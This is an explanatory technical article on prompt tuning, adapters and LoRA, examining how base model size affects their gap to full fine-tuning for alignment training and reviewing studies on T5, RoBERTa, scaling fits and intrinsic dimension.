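# How base model size determines what prompt tuning and adapters can achieve for alignment

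## Soft prompts, adapters and alignment training

Prompt tuning and adapters change the behaviour of a pretrained language model by training a small number of parameters, often well under 1% of the total, while the pretrained weights stay frozen. Full fine-tuning, the usual alternative, can change every weight. Developers use both approaches for alignment training, the stage meant to make a pretrained model helpful, honest and harmless. On many standard language tasks, prompt tuning and adapters perform worse than full fine-tuning on small models but come close to it on large ones. It is therefore worth examining whether base model size (the number of parameters in the pretrained model) matters in the same way for alignment.

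### The pretrained model and full fine-tuning

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding table. The length of these vectors, d, is the model's width. The vectors pass through a stack of L layers, each with two parts. The attention part computes a query vector for every position in the sequence, compares it with the key vectors of the positions available to it, and takes an average of those positions' value vectors, weighted by how well query and key match:

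Attn(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Softmax turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and d_k is the length of a key. A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, in separate attention heads. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. It widens the vector, typically to 4d numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function and projects the result back down to d. Each part adds its output to its input. The vectors at any intermediate point are called hidden states, and the model uses the final ones to compute a probability for each possible next token.

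Most of a model's parameters are in its layers' weight matrices. With the proportions just given, each layer has about 4d² weights in attention and 8d² in the feed-forward network, so a model with L layers has roughly 12Ld² parameters, plus its embedding table.

Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights Φ₀ and moves all of them. For a dataset of inputs x and target outputs y, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as

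maximise over Φ: Σ₍x,y₎ Σₜ log P_Φ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Training raises the probability of each target token, given the input and the target's earlier tokens. The trained weights are Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model itself. Training therefore takes a lot of computation, and storage needs grow quickly because every task needs its own full copy. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of about 16 GB of memory per billion parameters, or about 128 GB for a model with 8 billion. A lightweight method keeps the same objective but trains far fewer numbers.

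### How the lightweight methods work

A text prompt can steer a frozen model, but its tokens must come from a fixed vocabulary. Prompt tuning, introduced in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), removes that restriction. The embedded input is a matrix X with n rows of d numbers. The soft prompt is a matrix P with p rows of the same length, which need not match any real token. The model processes the combined matrix [P; X]. Training backpropagates the loss through the whole frozen network but updates only P. The rows of P can start from random values, the embeddings of common words, or the embeddings of the labels the model should output.

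Deep prompts extend the idea to every layer. Prefix tuning, the best-known version, prepends trainable vectors P_k and P_v to the keys and values in each attention computation. Lester and colleagues point out that the vectors a deep prompt inserts at a given layer are the same for every input, whereas a soft prompt passes through the frozen layers along with the text, so its later representations can depend on that text.

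A bottleneck adapter is a small network inserted between existing components. In the design that Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, it projects a hidden state h from d numbers down to m, applies a nonlinear function σ, projects back up to d and adds the result to h:

h ← h + σ(h W_down) W_up

Each layer receives two of these modules, one after attention and one after the feed-forward network. Their weights start near zero, so the adapted model at first behaves almost exactly like the original. Houlsby and colleagues observed that training may fail if the adapted model starts out too different from the original. They also retrained the layers' normalisation parameters and the final classifier.

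Bias-only tuning adds no module. Many of the network's linear maps have the form Wx + b, and in *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) froze every W and trained only the bias vectors b and a task classifier. The choice of parameters matters. On BERT-Base, a small Google transformer, training the biases gave an average score of 82.4 on the GLUE suite of English language tasks, while training an equal number of parameters picked at random from across the model gave 78.5.

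LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes the weight matrices themselves, but only by a matrix of restricted form:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

W has d_out rows and d_in columns. B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns, where r, the rank, is small. Training starts with A random and B zero, so the initial update is zero. The constant α scales the update, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune the learning rate when the rank changes. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices, but practitioners now treat the choice of matrices as open. After training, a developer can add the scaled BA into W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original, whereas a prompt uses up part of the input length on every call. With a high enough rank in every matrix, LoRA approaches full fine-tuning, while adding more prompt vectors only leads to a model with no room for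 long inputs. Li and colleagues describe LoRA as the de facto standard among lightweight methods.

The word "adapter" has several meanings. Houlsby and colleagues used it for the bottleneck module. *Adapters* (2023), a paper on a software library, extends it to any method that is both parameter-efficient and modular. The useful definition for comparing methods falls between these two. An adapter in this sense is a small trainable module or weight update added to a frozen model, which includes LoRA but excludes soft prompts.

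### One form for all of them

For all their differences, these methods do the same kind of thing to the network. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, rewrote bottleneck adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA as changes to particular hidden states, and Su, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Model Scaling on Parameter-efficient Tuning*, put prompt tuning and bias-only tuning in the same form:

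h_out = f(h_in) + Δh

where f is the frozen component. For LoRA, Δh is (α/r)BAx, with x the input to the matrix. For a bottleneck adapter it is the σ term above. For bias-only tuning it is simply the new bias minus the old one, a constant shift that does not depend on the input at that point.

Prompts take one more step. Attention weights must sum to one, so any weight that goes to the prompt comes out of the share that the text would have had. He and colleagues show that the output of an attention head with a deep prompt is

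(1 − λ)h + λa

Here h is the head's output without the prompt, a is the output that attention to the prompt vectors alone would give, and λ is the total attention weight on those vectors. Rearranging this weighted average as h + λ(a − h) gives Δh = λ(a − h). A soft prompt has this effect in the first layer, where the frozen matrices compute its keys and values from P. In every case Δh describes only the change at the point where the method acts, and that change then alters later hidden states.

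### Counting the trained parameters

A soft prompt of p tokens has p × d parameters. Lester and colleagues used 100 tokens by default on T5, a family of Google models that comes in five sizes:

| Model | Width | Total parameters | 100-token prompt | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 512 | 77 million | 51,200 | 0.066% |
| T5-Base | 768 | 248 million | 76,800 | 0.031% |
| T5-Large | 1,024 | 783 million | 102,400 | 0.013% |
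| T5-XL | 2,048 | 2.8 billion | 204,800 | 0.0072% |
| T5-XXL | 4,096 | 11.1 billion | 409,600 | 0.0037% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the prompt grows eightfold and the model about 145-fold, so the trained share of parameters shrinks by a factor of 18. The paper gives this share as 0.019% for T5-Large, which does not match its own parameter counts.

LoRA has r(d_in + d_out) parameters per matrix. At rank 8, a square matrix of width 512 needs 8,192 trained numbers in place of 262,144, or 3.1%. At width 4,096 it needs 65,536 in place of 16.8 million, or 0.39%. The same pattern holds for the other methods, as a rough calculation shows for a plain stack of L layers with 12d² weights each:

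| Method | Trained parameters | Approximate share of layer weights |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, p tokens | pd | p / (12dL) |
| Deep prompt, l vectors per layer | 2ldL | l / (6d) |
| Bottleneck adapters, two per layer | 2L(2md + d + m) | m / (3d) |
| Bias-only tuning | about 11dL | 0.9 / d |
| LoRA on query and value matrices | 4rdL | r / (3d) |

Unlike the other methods, a soft prompt does not need more parameters as the model gets deeper. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Hu and colleagues tuned it with 3.2 million trainable parameters for a soft prompt and 14.2 million for bias-only tuning. Their two LoRA settings used 4.7 million and 37.7 million, which correspond to ranks 1 and 8 on the query and value matrices.

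These counts complicate any comparison across model sizes, because the number of trained parameters rises with model width even when the prompt length or rank is fixed. If a lightweight method does better on a larger model, the improvement may come from the base model or from the extra trained parameters, and the comparison alone is not enough to separate the two effects.

### What alignment training optimises, and how developers score it

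Most experiments on these methods used tasks with a known right answer. Alignment training has less clearly defined targets, and it comes in several forms.

Supervised training on demonstrations is the simplest method. People, or a stronger model, write good responses to a range of requests, and training maximises the objective given earlier for full fine-tuning, with the request as x and the response as y. The direct score is the loss on demonstrations held back from training. This takes little compute but is only loosely related to quality, because a good answer may share few words with the reference response. Developers therefore also report win rates. A human or another language model compares two systems' answers to the same request, and a system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

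Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). In direct preference optimisation, a widely used version, training minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed copy from before this stage, σ is here the logistic function, and β controls how closely the model should stay to that copy. The loss falls as the model raises the preferred response, relative to the reference, more than the rejected one. An adapter is convenient here, since switching it off recovers the model as it stood before the adapter was attached, and no second copy is needed. The direct score is the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly; win rates again serve as the broader test.

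In reinforcement learning the model generates its own responses and receives a number for each. The number may come from a reward model trained on human preferences, or from a program that checks the answer, as in mathematics. Training typically maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

that is, the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Average reward is the direct score, and a treacherous one when the reward is itself a trained model, because a system can find responses that score well and that people dislike. Careful evaluations report the amount of drift as well, and have somebody other than the reward model judge the answers.

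None of these scores covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together, so developers add separate tests. Win rates mostly reflect helpfulness. A common measure of honesty is the share of truthful answers to questions that invite a popular misconception. For harmlessness, evaluators count how often a model produces toxic text or complies with dangerous requests, including requests disguised to get around its training. They also need to count refusals of innocent requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect harmlessness score.

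### The question of size

For a given alignment target, the measured effect of base model size on what a lightweight method achieves depends partly on the metric. The most common metric is the gap, which is the score of full fine-tuning minus the score of the lightweight method on the same base model, data and test. Another is the recovery fraction, which is the share of full fine-tuning's improvement over the base model that the lightweight method achieves. Suppose a small base model scores 40, rising to 60 with full fine-tuning and 50 with an adapter, while a large one scores 80, rising to 84 and 82. The gap falls from 10 points to 2, but the adapter recovers half of the improvement in both cases. A narrowing gap may therefore mean only that the larger model had less left to gain.

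Ben-Zaken and colleagues distinguish teaching a model new capabilities from exposing those it acquired in pretraining, which is often called elicitation. They take the success of bias-only tuning as support for elicitation, but their evidence comes from small BERT-type models on language-understanding tasks, and full fine-tuning overtook their method on a question-answering task once the training set grew large. If alignment is mostly elicitation, a larger base model should help a lightweight method because it has more capabilities to elicit. To the extent that alignment must teach something new, the number and location of the trained parameters should matter more.

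## How the gap to full fine-tuning changes with model size

Most claims that lightweight methods catch up on large models are claims about the gap. A little algebra connects the gap G to the recovery fraction R:

G = (1 − R)(S_full − S₀)

where S₀ is the base model's score before training and S_full its score after full fine-tuning. Near a test's ceiling, where S_full − S₀ is small, the gap can shrink even while the recovery fraction gets worse. Suppose a small model scores 50 before training, 70 after full fine-tuning and 60 with an adapter, while a large one scores 90, 95 and 92. The gap falls from 10 points to 3, and the recovery fraction falls too, from 50% to 40%.

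The recovery fraction R is sensitive to small errors when full fine-tuning improves the score only slightly. If full fine-tuning adds two points, an error of one point in the adapter's score changes R by 0.5. S₀ can also be hard to measure on classification tasks, because a model may score badly before training only because it does not produce the expected label words. Where a study gives no usable S₀, the score from always choosing the most common answer is a reasonable substitute.

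### Prompt tuning on five sizes of T5

The best-known evidence for a size trend comes from Lester and colleagues, who trained soft prompts on all five T5 models, from 77 million to 11.1 billion parameters. They used SuperGLUE, which has eight English language-understanding tasks, such as answering yes/no questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and working out what a pronoun refers to. Each task had its own 100-token prompt, which started from the embeddings of the answer labels and trained for 30,000 steps. Scores are averages over three runs.

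They compared these prompts with two versions of full fine-tuning. For the single-task baseline, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each task, which mirrors the prompt set-up. For the multi-task baseline, which was stronger, they fine-tuned one model on all the tasks together, with the task's name in the input and some additional pronoun data.

Prompt tuning trailed full fine-tuning on smaller models but became more competitive as model size increased. On the largest model, T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, it matched even the multi-task baseline while using over 20,000 times fewer task-specific parameters. Its average SuperGLUE score on that model was 90.5.

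Some of that parity may be a ceiling effect. On T5-XXL the prompts averaged 98.8 on COPA, a test of cause and effect, about 99 on CB, a test of entailment, and 95.8 on the pronoun task WSC. The development sets for these tasks have only 100, 56 and 104 examples, so one answer on CB is worth almost two points. Other tasks left more room for improvement. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the prompts scored 76.2.

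A ceiling does not explain the rest of the experiment, though. Lester and colleagues also varied the training set-up at every size, and T5-XXL was consistently the least sensitive to the changes:

| What they varied | Smaller models | T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length, from 1 to 150 tokens | Most needed more than one token; gains were marginal beyond 20 | Strong results with a single token |
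| Starting values: random, common words or answer labels | Large differences, with answer labels best | Differences disappeared |
| Extra pretraining on ordinary text, up to 100,000 steps | Longer generally helped more | Modest gains; even a short period was enough |

T5-XXL's advantage cannot come just from the extra trained parameters that a wider model has in each prompt token. It did well with a one-token prompt of 4,096 parameters, less than a tenth as many as in T5-Small's default prompt.

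### When a larger model did worse

The extra pretraining in the last row of the table was meant to offset an effect of T5's original pretraining task, span corruption. This task replaces stretches of text with special markers and trains the model to produce the missing text, also separated by markers. A model trained only this way was never trained on natural input without markers, and every output it learned to produce began with one. Lester and colleagues suspected that full fine-tuning could easily undo this tendency but that a prompt could not, since the weights that produce the output stay frozen. By default, they therefore first trained T5 to continue ordinary text for another 100,000 steps, about 10% of the original number of pretraining steps.

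Without this step, the size trend did not hold. T5-Small outperformed T5-Base, T5-Large and T5-XL, even though T5-XL has 37 times as many parameters. On many tasks the three mid-sized models never learned to output a valid label and scored zero. Most often they copied part of the input or produced nothing. The three runs at each size gave similar results, so random seeds were not the cause. Adding a marker to the start of the target answers to make them look more like the pretraining data helped little.

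Only the smallest of the five models and the largest, T5-XXL, performed well with span corruption alone. Base model size alone is unlikely to explain this pattern. Size helped consistently only once the models had learned to continue ordinary text, so anyone comparing models with different pretraining may mistake an effect of pretraining for one of size.

### Deep prompts on small models

The gap follows a different trend with model size depending on the lightweight method, which suggests that it does not depend mainly on the base model. *P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) compared deep prompts with soft prompts and full fine-tuning on four models: BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, each with a little over 300 million parameters, and two sizes of GLM, with 2 billion and 10 billion.

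Their results on BoolQ, the yes/no question task, show the pattern. The recovery fractions below are a calculation from their scores, with S₀ set to 62.2, the score from answering "yes" every time:

| Model | Parameters | Full fine-tuning | Soft prompt | Deep prompt | Soft prompt gap | Deep prompt gap | Soft prompt recovery | Deep prompt recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 335 million | 77.7 | 67.2 | 75.8 | 10.5 | 1.9 | 32% | 88% |
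| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 86.9 | 62.3 | 84.8 | 24.6 | 2.1 | 0% | 91% |
| GLM-xlarge | 2 billion | 88.3 | 79.7 | 87.0 | 8.6 | 1.3 | 67% | 95% |
| GLM-xxlarge | 10 billion | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 100% | 100% |

For soft prompts, the two largest models support the trend that Lester and colleagues found. Both metrics improve sharply between 2 and 10 billion parameters, and a ceiling cannot explain the change because full fine-tuning scores almost the same on the two GLM models. Deep prompts start within about two points of full fine-tuning, so they have little gap to close. The same holds across BoolQ, CB, COPA and the reading task MultiRC. On these four tasks, the average soft prompt gap falls from 9.1 points at 2 billion parameters to 0.6 at 10 billion, while the average deep prompt gap stays between −0.6 and 1.1 for all four models.

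The two small models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, are nearly the same size, but the gap between soft prompts and full fine-tuning is more than twice as large on RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa-large performs much better than BERT-large after full fine-tuning, yet with a soft prompt it did no better than always answering "yes". The soft prompt failed to use the extra ability that full fine-tuning did. Better pretraining can evidently widen the gap at a fixed size.

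The methods differed even more on harder tasks. In SQuAD 1.1, a model marks the words in a passage that answer a question, and the F1 score gives partial credit when those words overlap with the correct answer. Full fine-tuning scored 91.1 on BERT-large, 94.6 on RoBERTa-large and 95.5 on the 750-million-parameter DeBERTa-xlarge. On the same three models, soft prompts scored 8.5, 12.0 and 19.0, and deep prompts scored 86.0, 94.4 and 95.7.

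Besides making the prompt deeper, Liu and colleagues made it larger and replaced label words with a small trained classifier. Their deep prompts have between 0.1% and 3% as many parameters as the model, compared with about 0.01% for soft prompts. The classifier made little difference when they tested it separately on RoBERTa-large. The location of the prompt vectors matters as well as their number, because when they put the same number at different depths in BERT-large, later layers always worked better than earlier ones.

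In their results, full fine-tuning and deep prompts with RoBERTa-large both scored 63.5 on WSC, which is exactly the score from always giving the more common answer. This tie is not meaningful, because neither method had learned the task. Even so, the results as a whole suggest that the gap to full fine-tuning depends on the particular combination of method and base model, and that the steep improvement with size is largely specific to soft prompts.

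### Separating model size from data and trained parameters

Both of these studies used fixed datasets. In *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead varied model size, pretraining data, fine-tuning data and the number of trained parameters one at a time. They pretrained two families of bilingual decoder models (which predict text from left to right) with 1 to 16 billion parameters. They then compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and soft prompts on English–German translation, English–Chinese translation, and summarisation in four languages.

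To describe the results, they fitted a formula for the loss on test data:

L = A / (X^α · D^β) + E

Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples and X is whichever other factor is under study, such as the size of the base model. E is the part of the loss that would remain however large X and D became. The exponents α and β give the rate at which the rest, the reducible loss, falls as X and D increase. With model size as X, the fitted exponents were:

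| Task | Exponent | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Model size, α | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| | Data, β | 0.15 | 0.081 | 0.051 |
| English–Chinese | Model size, α | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| | Data, β | 0.14 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Summarisation | Model size, α | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| | Data, β | 0.087 | 0.030 | 0.025 |

For LoRA and soft prompts, model size matters much more than data. Doubling the base model's size cuts LoRA's reducible loss on English–German by 22%, while doubling the data cuts it by about 5%. On every task, full fine-tuning gains more from extra data than either method does, so more data tends to improve its results relative to theirs.

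The number of trained parameters had almost no effect. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues raised LoRA's rank from 4 to 128 and the prompt's length from 50 to 600 tokens. The fitted exponents for these changes were all below 0.005, and one was slightly negative. Even the largest exponent implies that 32 times as many LoRA parameters would cut the reducible loss by only 1.5%. Together with the one-token prompts on T5-XXL, this is good evidence that lightweight methods work better on larger models because of the base model itself, not because its greater width adds trained parameters. The evidence doesn't settle whether this holds for tasks that put more new information into the model, where rank may matter much more.

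This study is less clear than it first appears on whether the gap shrinks. Zhang and colleagues write that larger models narrow it substantially, but their exponents for model size are higher for full fine-tuning on all three tasks. On summarisation, doubling the base model cuts the reducible loss of full fine-tuning by 15%, compared with about 7% for the lightweight methods. The gap can still narrow, because an exponent describes a proportional change and the gap is a difference. If a larger model cuts a lightweight method's reducible loss of 1.0 by 20%, the loss falls by 0.20. If it cuts full fine-tuning's reducible loss of 0.5 by 30%, the loss falls by only 0.15, so the gap narrows even though full fine-tuning improved at the faster rate.

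The lightweight methods were trained on 8,000 to 100,000 examples, whereas full fine-tuning started at 100,000 for English–German and summarisation and at a million for English–Chinese. The ranges share only the 100,000-example point for the first two tasks and do not overlap for English–Chinese, so most of the visible distance between the curves does not compare the methods on equal amounts of data. The fitted formula implies that the dataset size at which full fine-tuning and LoRA have equal reducible losses falls as the base model grows. On that reading, full fine-tuning would become worthwhile with less data on a larger model.

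The fits also call for some caution. They are based on four model sizes and were tested on a held-out 16-billion-parameter model, whose results they predicted poorly for LoRA and soft prompts on English–Chinese. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of sizes and to unstable pretraining of the 16-billion-parameter model. They also chose learning rates on the 1-billion-parameter model and reused them for the larger ones.

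Lightweight methods can outperform full fine-tuning when the test data differs from the training data. After training on one language pair, the models that Zhang and colleagues adapted with LoRA or soft prompts generally translated from other languages better than the fully fine-tuned ones, particularly when the base model was large. Lester and colleagues found a similar pattern in question answering. After training on SQuAD, prompt tuning and full fine-tuning scored almost the same on SQuAD itself (94.8 and 94.9), but prompt tuning did much better on questions from school textbooks (66.8 against 54.3). This matters for alignment because developers want a model to behave well on requests unlike those in its training set.

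### Choosing and scoring on the same data

Lester and colleagues saved several versions of each prompt during training, picked the best using the SuperGLUE development sets, and reported its score on those same sets. This is common practice because SuperGLUE's organisers keep the test answers private and limit submissions, but it favours versions that scored well by chance. *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) identified this problem in both *P-Tuning v2* and Lester and colleagues' work, and measured its effect.

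They took RTE, a small entailment task, and split its development set in half. One half always supplied the final score. To choose when to stop training, they used either the other half, as good practice requires, or the scoring half itself. They repeated each experiment 20 times on RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of RoBERTa-large:

| Method | Accuracy, separate halves | Accuracy, same half | Inflation |
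|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 79.3 | 79.6 | 0.3 |
| Bottleneck adapters | 76.6 | 78.4 | 1.9 |
| LoRA | 75.1 | 77.7 | 2.6 |
| Bias-only tuning | 66.8 | 68.2 | 1.4 |
| Deep prompts | 57.8 | 67.2 | 9.4 |

The flawed procedure inflated the scores of every lightweight method more than those of full fine-tuning. For deep prompts, it reduced the apparent gap from 21 points to 12. The exact figures are noisy because each half had only about 140 examples, but the direction of the bias casts doubt on any claim of parity based on the same procedure.

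Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on 12 tasks with separate sets for selection and scoring. The average scores depended heavily on the amount of training data:

| Training examples | Full fine-tuning | Bottleneck adapters | LoRA | Bias-only tuning | Deep prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 (3 tasks) | 62.7 | 69.0 | 70.6 | 67.1 | 53.5 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 (5 tasks) | 79.8 | 79.4 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
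| Over 10,000 (4 tasks) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 90.4 |

Overfitting contributed a lot to full fine-tuning's poor results on the smallest tasks. On COPA, where each question has two possible answers, it averaged 54.7, barely better than guessing. On the largest tasks it beat every lightweight method, but by about one point or less.

Deep prompts do worse here than Liu and colleagues reported. Much of the shortfall comes from unreliable training. The best of the repeated runs came close to full fine-tuning on most tasks, but the average run did not. Liu and colleagues reported a single run, so the parity they found on small models probably reflects a good run rather than an average one. Parity holds up better on large datasets, where the averages for deep prompts and full fine-tuning differed by 0.9 points.

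Chen and colleagues used one base model, so they did not test the size trend directly. The flawed procedure could have created the trend that Lester and colleagues found only if it inflated prompt scores more on large models than on small ones. That seems unlikely, because T5-XXL's results varied so little between set-ups that selection could inflate them less. The claim that prompt tuning exactly matches full fine-tuning at 11 billion parameters is more open to doubt, since a bias of a point or two would be enough to hide a small gap.

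The full fine-tuning baseline is also open to doubt. Lester and colleagues kept the T5 library's default learning rate of 0.001, and the only search they describe for the single-task version is over batch size. But their appendix counts 37 search trials for that baseline and 40 for prompt tuning, so they did not neglect it. Strictly speaking, the two methods also did not share a base model, because prompt tuning used models with the extra 100,000 steps of pretraining, while the baselines started from the original checkpoints.

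### Learning rates, and where the earlier results stand

Earlier studies disagree on whether adapters do better or worse than full fine-tuning at a given model size. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Ding and colleagues (2023) that covered more than 100 tasks on T5-Base and found LoRA 1.96 points below full fine-tuning on average. *Efficient Prompt Tuning by Multi-Space Projection and Prompt Fusion* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists results for the same model in which LoRA is ahead, 85.3 to 84.9 on the GLUE tasks and 76.5 to 73.9 on five SuperGLUE tasks.

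The second comparison is consistent with what Chen and colleagues found about data. LoRA's entire lead on SuperGLUE comes from WSC and CB, which have 554 and 250 training examples. On the two largest GLUE tasks, each with more than 360,000 examples, full fine-tuning is ahead by 0.5 and 2.6 points. The choice of tasks can therefore reverse the result even when the base model stays the same.

Learning rates can have a similar effect. Alderete and colleagues trained two matched 400-million-parameter models, an encoder (which reads the whole input at once) and a decoder, to label user prompts as safe or unsafe. This task is closer to alignment than most of the tests in this literature. They used about 29,000 training examples, rank-16 LoRA on every linear layer, and up to 15 random seeds for each setting.

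With learning rates fixed at conventional values, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points on both the encoder and the decoder. The researchers then ran the same learning-rate search for both methods on the encoder, and the gap shrank to within a margin they had set beforehand. They did not run this search on the decoder, so it is unclear whether its gap has the same cause.

They also found that the gap depends on what the model learns to write. At the original learning rates, training LoRA to give a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 points and closed the gap, while training it to add an irrelevant sentence of the same length did not. Most safety classifiers learn from labels alone, but demonstrations for alignment training are usually full responses, so the gap measured in label-only experiments may poorly predict the gap in alignment training.

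LoRA can fall short of full fine-tuning even on a large base model. Alderete and colleagues describe work by Biderman and colleagues (2024) on code and mathematics with Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning in both continued pretraining and instruction tuning, a form of supervised training on demonstrations. Rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning.

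The evidence therefore best supports the 2021 finding in its original, narrow form. Two research groups, using different model families, found that soft prompts do much worse than full fine-tuning on small models but come close to it at around 10 billion parameters, at least on English classification. The evidence for a size trend is much weaker for adapters and deep prompts. On classification, they can be within a point or two of full fine-tuning at a few hundred million parameters, and the remaining difference is small enough that the dataset, random seed or learning rate can change which method scores higher.

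The learning rate complicates the size comparisons too. Lester and colleagues trained their prompts at a learning rate of 0.3 on every T5 model, and Zhang and colleagues carried theirs over from 1 billion parameters to 16 billion. If the best learning rate changes with model size, and does so differently for each method, part of any measured trend reflects how well a fixed rate suited each model.

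## Intrinsic dimension and its link to model size

Zhang and colleagues found that adding trained parameters barely helped, while a larger base model helped a lot. One explanation is that a larger pretrained model needs to change in fewer ways to learn a new task. Intrinsic dimension is an attempt to measure this. It is the smallest number of free directions training needs to reach a set share, usually 90%, of full fine-tuning's score. In the best-known measurements, which helped motivate LoRA, it falls as pretrained models grow.

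### How to measure it

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, illustrate the idea with a toy model of 1,000 parameters. The loss is zero when the first 100 parameters sum to 1, the next 100 sum to 2, and so on for ten groups. A solution has to meet only ten conditions, and from any solution there are 990 independent directions in which the parameters can move without raising the loss. The intrinsic dimension is what remains:

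D = d_int + s

Here D is the number of parameters (1,000), s is the dimension of the set of solutions (990) and d_int is the intrinsic dimension (10).

Nobody can count the conditions for a real network this way, so Li and colleagues estimate their number by training:

1. Take the starting weights θ₀ and draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns. Both stay fixed from then on.
2. Write the model's weights as θ = θ₀ + Pθ_d, where θ_d is a list of d numbers that all start at zero.
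3. Train only θ_d. Each of its numbers shifts all the weights at once, in fixed random proportions.
4. Repeat with a larger d until the score reaches the target.

In the toy problem this first succeeds at d = 10, because a random flat subspace of d dimensions can be expected to meet a flat set of s dimensions only if d + s is at least D. For example, a random line in three-dimensional space almost always meets a given plane but almost always misses a given line. The solution sets of real networks are not flat, so researchers have to find the smallest d that works by experiment.

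The usual target is 90% of the score from ordinary training, and the smallest d that reaches it is called d₉₀. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 0.9 × 85% = 76.5%. Li and colleagues first tried to match the full score, but the number of dimensions this required varied widely. Matching a well-tuned model could take almost D dimensions, while far fewer could be enough if the restriction slightly improved the score, as it can by reducing overfitting.

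A model can reach the 90% target and still fall well short of full fine-tuning. In the example, the gap at d₉₀ is 8.5 points, whereas adapters often come within one or two points of full fine-tuning on classification. On a balanced yes/no task, where guessing scores 50, reaching 76.5 gives a recovery fraction of 76%. On a task where always giving the more common answer scores 67, the same score gives a fraction of only 53%.

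### Size alone did not lower it

Li and colleagues trained their networks from random starting weights. One network, with 199,210 parameters, had a d₉₀ of about 750 for classifying handwritten digits. They then measured 20 networks of the same type with different depths and widths. The largest had 24 times as many parameters as the smallest, but d₉₀ varied by a factor of only 1.33, and some of that variation was probably noise. Nearly every added parameter increased s, the redundancy of the solution.

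The task and the architecture mattered much more. A convolutional network, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, had a d₉₀ of 290 on the same digits. Scrambling the pixels in the same way in every image raised its d₉₀ to 1,400. A fully connected network needed 190,000 dimensions to memorise random labels for 50,000 images. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network with 1.2 million parameters needed more than 500,000 dimensions.

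A larger network therefore does not automatically have a lower intrinsic dimension. If larger language models do, the cause must involve what they learn in pretraining.

### Measurements on BERT and RoBERTa

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the same procedure to pretrained models, with the pretrained weights as θ₀. An ordinary random matrix was impractical. For RoBERTa-Large at d = 1,000, it would have taken up 1.42 terabytes. They used the Fastfood transform instead, which builds the projection from a few structured pieces:

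M = HGΠHB

H is a Hadamard matrix, a fixed pattern of plus and minus ones that a computer can multiply by quickly without storing it. G and B are diagonal matrices, with random normal values in G and random signs in B, and Π is a random reordering. Training still changes only d numbers.

They also introduced a layer-aware variant, since some layers may matter more than others for a given task. For a model with m layers, it spends m of the d numbers on one scale λ per layer:

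θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ P(θ_{d−m})ᵢ

The remaining d − m numbers go through the random projection, and λᵢ scales the resulting change to layer i. These scales, which the layer-unaware method lacks, let training concentrate the change in the layers where it helps and leave others close to their pretrained weights.

The two tasks in their main table both ask whether two texts mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs of sentences and QQP about 363,000 pairs of questions. The values of d₉₀ were:

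| Model | MRPC, layer-aware | MRPC, layer-unaware | QQP, layer-aware | QQP, layer-unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million parameters, reached the MRPC target with only 207 trained numbers, while RoBERTa-Base needed 896. The Large model needed fewer than the Base model of the same family in seven of the eight comparisons.

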